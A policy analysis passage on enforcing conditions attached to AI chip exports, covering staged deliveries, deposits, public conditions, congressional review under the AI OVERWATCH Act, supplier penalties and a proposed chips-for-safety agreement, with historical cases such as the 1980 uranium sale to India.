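The buyer would lose more than it gained by breaching after any of the first three batches, but would gain by breaching after the fourth. A patient buyer would wait for the fifth batch and then breach at no risk, so instalments delay a breach more than they prevent it. The delay can still be valuable because chips age quickly. With six months between batches, the last arrives two years after the first.

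The supplier could deliver the largest batch last. With four batches of 10,000 and a final one of 60,000, the expected loss after the fourth would be $90 million instead of $30 million. But the buyer would have to run its data centre at no more than 40% of its planned size until the last batch arrived.

#### When everyone knows the last date

The table assumes that the chance of a cut-off stays at 15%. This may not hold if both sides know that the fifth batch is the last and no other recipients are watching.

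Once the fifth batch arrives, the buyer will breach, and the condition-setter knows this when it decides whether to release that batch. It will release the batch if it wants the sale more than it minds the breach, and withhold it otherwise, regardless of how the buyer has behaved. The buyer's conduct after the fourth batch therefore has no effect on whether the fifth arrives, so the buyer may as well breach after the fourth. The same reasoning then applies to the fourth batch, the third and the second, so the threat of withholding later batches does not deter a breach even at the start.

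Few buyers reason this far ahead, and the argument fails if the buyer wants something after the fifth batch. For example, a buyer might hope for another order, worth $1 billion to it, that it would lose if the condition-setter caught and punished a breach. At the same 15% risk, the buyer is better off complying after the fifth batch if it thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of getting that order.

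Buyers of AI chips usually want to order again, and Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they cannot avoid this need by stockpiling. The need for repairs can also give officials leverage. The Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that the current version lets them do so with US permission. A ban would have used up this leverage at once, whereas officials can grant or refuse permission each time a machine needs work.

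A refundable deposit would work even if the buyer never ordered again. In the example, the deposit would have to be about $333 million, roughly a tenth of the price of 100,000 chips at $34,000 each.

### Few conditions, stated in public

A short list of measurable conditions makes a breach easier to recognise. Under the November rule on remote access, for example, a data centre exceeds the limit if it lets Chinese companies use more than 757 H100s. IMF programmes with more binding conditions were also more likely to collapse. But people can stay within a numerical limit and still defeat its purpose, as a Chinese developer could by renting 700 chips from each of ten operators.

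Outsiders did not know the conditions on chips for the Gulf, which was a more basic problem. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute think tank in Washington, Soliman (2026) calls on the Commerce Department to publish its security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain. Soliman argues that chip makers and data-centre operators would then know what they had to do and could invest with more confidence, and that all trusted partners would follow the same standards on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries.

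Soliman argues for publishing the requirements mainly on investment grounds, but publication would also help enforcement. A company that had read the requirements could not easily claim to have misunderstood them, and journalists or members of Congress could recognise a breach. If Humain and a Kenyan data centre had the same terms, each would also learn more from how BIS treated the other, so BIS would have more to gain from acting on a breach.

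BIS would also have to publish inspection results, at least in summary, to show whether anyone met the published requirements. Publishing the requirements would leave BIS less free to offer different countries different terms, and smugglers could study the rules for gaps. BIS could limit the smuggling risk by publishing the standards but keeping the dates and methods of inspections secret. BIS exempted G42 from licensing in July 2026, after the proposal was made, so the proposal now matters more for Humain and for countries still negotiating.

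Soliman also wants a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because chips lose value during delays. This could weaken enforcement. If BIS promises delivery within 90 days, an unfinished inspection becomes BIS's problem instead of the buyer's, unless the 90 days start only when the buyer has shown compliance.

### Who must act and who judges

Officials who want to avoid a quarrel usually do nothing, which under an ordinary licence lets access continue. If access instead stops unless the recipient shows compliance, inaction ends it. IMF programmes work this way, and so does G42's approval, which expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts. In Africa, though, the IMF's automatic suspensions were much shorter for countries with powerful friends, so making access stop automatically mainly shifts the political pressure to the decision to resume it.

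Making continued access depend on a completed check can punish recipients for an agency's delays. BIS left 99 of its 642 checks in China and Hong Kong open long after they were due. If those buyers had needed a completed check to keep receiving goods, some would have lost access because a specialist had not filled in a form. An agency that cannot finish its checks on time will probably start granting extensions to everyone.

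#### Uranium for India

An outside body can help decide whether a recipient has breached a condition, because it has less to lose by finding a breach. The United States tried this with nuclear fuel. India applied in September 1978 and August 1979 for American uranium to fuel its Tarapur power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent US agency, did not find that the applications met the legal criteria, because several Indian nuclear facilities were outside international safeguards (inspections that check for military use). Under the law, the decision then went to the president.

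In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), President Carter told Congress that he was issuing an executive order to authorise the export of 39,718 kg of uranium to India. A State Department official said that a major reason was the wish for closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980).

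Congress could still have stopped the shipment if both chambers had voted against it. The House voted against it, 299 to 98, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). ThePrint reports that Carter telephoned several senators before their vote. The Senate allowed the shipment, 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Because the commission was independent, officials could not pretend that India had met the criteria, and Carter had to make the exception in public. But the commission could not withhold the uranium if the president disagreed. An outside body with only this much power leads the government to waive a condition openly, which is better than falsely certifying that it was met, but the recipient still gets access.

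It also matters who chooses the assessor. A draft US bill on AI safety, the FRONTIER Act, would put independent assessors inside companies that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, developers would choose their own assessors at first, and the Commerce Department would assign them once enough assessors had licences. Assessors chosen by the developer may worry about being replaced after a harsh report. Even assigned assessors could only recommend changes, and Commerce would decide whether to order them.

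### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to review chip licences themselves. Brian Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would require BIS to send two congressional committees each proposed licence for advanced chips to China, Russia and a few other countries at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to state the number of chips, the buyer and every licence condition, and certify that the sale had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer did not help the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking. Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days.

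In June, Mast offered a tougher text, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's defence bill. It would cancel existing licences for these countries and make BIS refuse any licence for the most powerful chips. BIS would also have to refuse all other licences until two weeks after the government gives Congress a national AI strategy.

Until the strategy arrived, the chips would therefore stay in the country if officials did nothing. After that, a licence could go ahead unless Congress blocked it with a joint resolution. This is a weak safeguard because the president, whose own administration would have proposed the licence, could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

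FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill applies the process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. But Kerr (2024), in *Arms Sales*, notes that Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution under that process. The process has also become weaker since 1976. Until Congress changed the law in 1986, it could use a resolution that needed no presidential signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet*. The 1980 uranium vote failed even though it did not need Carter's signature either.

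Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, proposes reversing the default for arms exports by requiring a joint resolution of approval. Applied to chips, this much stricter rule would allow a sale only if Congress approved it. But Congress would have to find time to vote on every licence, and BIS had approved 21 for China by May 2026.

The review might do more good by informing Congress. The records of those 21 approvals became public only in November. Under the Act, members would have seen Tencent's name before BIS approved its chips and could have asked questions. The public would learn less, because the June text lets a blocking resolution disclose only the buyer and the number and type of chips, not the licence conditions.

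An honest official would find it hard to certify that a ban on military use was enforceable, because BIS officers need China's permission to inspect a data centre there. But an administration determined to sell could sign the certification anyway. The Act as introduced also does not provide for a later review of whether buyers complied, so it would do little to help BIS notice a breach after delivery.

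#### Objections and latest status

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had endorsed a post saying that the Act would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present, said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that reviews would delay chip production. He suggested holding the review at the start of the application process. That would save time, but Congress would review a licence before BIS had settled its conditions.

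The Senate's version of the defence bill had comparable provisions, but the version the House passed did not, according to Kasanmascheff. The Korea Times reports that the White House contributed language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. By 3 December the relevant congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final bill. Eastland writes that the Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

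Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill and negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the 30-day review had survived. If it did not, the Act would temporarily ban some chips but would not change how the conditions on the rest are enforced.

### Penalties for suppliers and rewards for a good record

Governments can usually penalize a supplier more easily than a foreign buyer. When IBM computers ended up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Russia kept them, but an IBM subsidiary paid the maximum fine. The threat of a penalty also gives suppliers a reason to investigate their customers, which helps with the second step of enforcement, observing what recipients do.

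But a supplier that fears punishment may prefer not to know about breaches. The November rule deals with this by presuming that the supplier knew if a data centre withholds information about its customers. Smaller penalties for companies that report themselves also help, since otherwise a supplier that discovers a breach has a strong reason to hide it. Fear of punishment may also lead suppliers to refuse honest buyers that are small or unfamiliar and whose owners are hard to trace. A fine on the supplier alone lets the buyer keep using the chips, so the buyer has to lose something too, such as later deliveries or a deposit.

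Choosing recipients by their past conduct avoids some of these problems. A company that has already kept its chips secure for three years is a safer choice than one that promises to. This approach follows from the evidence on World Bank loans, where governments that reformed had mostly decided to reform on their own. It also gives companies more reason to comply now, because those with a good record get access later.

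However, a compliance record is less reliable when fewer checks support it. In 1998 BIS's parent department had checked one of 191 powerful computers in China, so the absence of known breaches there was very weak evidence of compliance. G42 gained licence-free access before it could build much of a record with its first chips.

Mast's June text would also exempt "trusted" American companies from some licences if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, limited ownership from countries such as China to 10% and met security standards. These conditions mostly concern what a company is, and only partly how it has behaved. The company would have to provide an annual "audit or attestation", and with an attestation it could vouch for itself.

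Selecting buyers by their record also shuts out newcomers. A small first batch could serve as a trial, with larger batches for companies that pass inspections. This would combine selection with the instalments described above. However, a buyer planning one large breach could comply until a large batch arrived.

### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Some researchers want to use access to chips to persuade countries to regulate dangerous AI. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor whether countries followed them. Participating exporters would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries found to comply, and a country that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem.

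The plan combines several of the design choices by making compliance a prior action, having an outside body judge it, and making refusal the default. It also needs only a few exporters to take part, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks they would take part because an unsafe AI system trained elsewhere could harm them, and because they would not want a country with lax rules to undercut their own companies.

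If the agency found that the UAE had allowed an unsafe training run, the exporters, above all the United States, would have to cut off supply, because the agency would hold no chips. The United States would have to give up sales and risk its military bases and Emirati investment, just as it would under its own licences today. Taiwan or the Netherlands could refuse to supply parts, but each would gain by leaving the dispute to others. The agency's finding would make the breach harder to deny, but exporters might still not act on it, just as Carter sent the uranium to India despite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding.

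It is even less clear who would cut off the United States. Nvidia and most of the largest AI developers are American, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, depends on American military support. The agreement could therefore discipline countries that import chips while leaving the United States, its most important member, almost free to ignore it. Belfield acknowledges a related complaint about the nuclear treaty, that it unfairly lets only some countries have a dangerous technology.

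The offer also has to be better than what a country can get without accepting the rules, because few governments would accept inspections in return for something they can already buy. When Belfield wrote in 2024, American export controls looked likely to stay strict. Since then, BIS has approved almost 880,000 chips for Chinese companies without asking China to regulate AI safety, and G42 can buy chips without a licence.

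Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in shared, secure facilities. The host could end a member's access without having to recover any chips. But if members had paid for the facilities, they would want guarantees against being shut out, especially after the June order on Fable 5. A rule that no single government could suspend a member would protect them, but it would also make it harder to suspend a member that had broken the safety rules. The same conflict would arise if countries shared access to a hosted model, while if they shared its weights, nobody could cut a member off.

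### Buyers who can go elsewhere

Strict enforcement may drive customers to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, gives the example of a law Tiahrt voted for, in which Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US rules. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law, and by then the Defense and State Departments had concluded that it was harming American industry and security.

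Tiahrt sees the same danger in AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. American technology companies make a related argument about the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking. Industry groups told Congress that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American products, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

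The Huawei figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover sales inside China, where the government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington would license them. Saudi and Malaysian companies face no such pressure and have so far been eager to buy American chips. The satellite case is stronger evidence, but it concerns a broad new restriction on a whole product, whereas enforcing an existing ban on resale to a foreign army would burden only buyers that wanted to make such sales. Tiahrt also supports stricter enforcement against prohibited buyers and the intermediaries who supply them.

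The lesson from satellites applies more directly to rules that officials cannot adjust. Mast's June text would stop BIS from changing the technical thresholds until two years after the AI strategy is finished. Chips improve so fast that the thresholds could be badly out of date by then.

The objection is stronger for models. A customer that dislikes an American developer's terms can download an open-weight Chinese model instead. Conditions on a hosted model will hold only while customers think it is enough better than the open-weight alternatives to justify accepting its terms.

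Flexibility can also preserve benefits that a cut-off would end. Supporters of the uranium shipment argued that it would keep American safeguards on the fuel already in India. In *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the White House said the Senate's vote would support talks on putting all of India's nuclear facilities under safeguards. India has never agreed to that, but the United States may have kept some control over the fuel it had supplied.

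A condition-setter can reduce a penalty and still deter a breach if the buyer believes the penalty will be imposed. In the earlier example, the buyer has received one batch of 20,000 chips and would earn $50 million from a breach, which inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting. If the only penalty is to cancel the other four batches, worth $800 million to the buyer, and the buyer sees a 10% chance that the condition-setter would do so after detecting a breach, the expected loss is $24 million, less than the gain. If the penalty is to cancel just one batch, worth $200 million, and the buyer sees a 90% chance of that, the expected loss is $54 million and the buyer does better to comply. The smaller penalty also leaves three batches to come, so the buyer has less reason to turn to Huawei.
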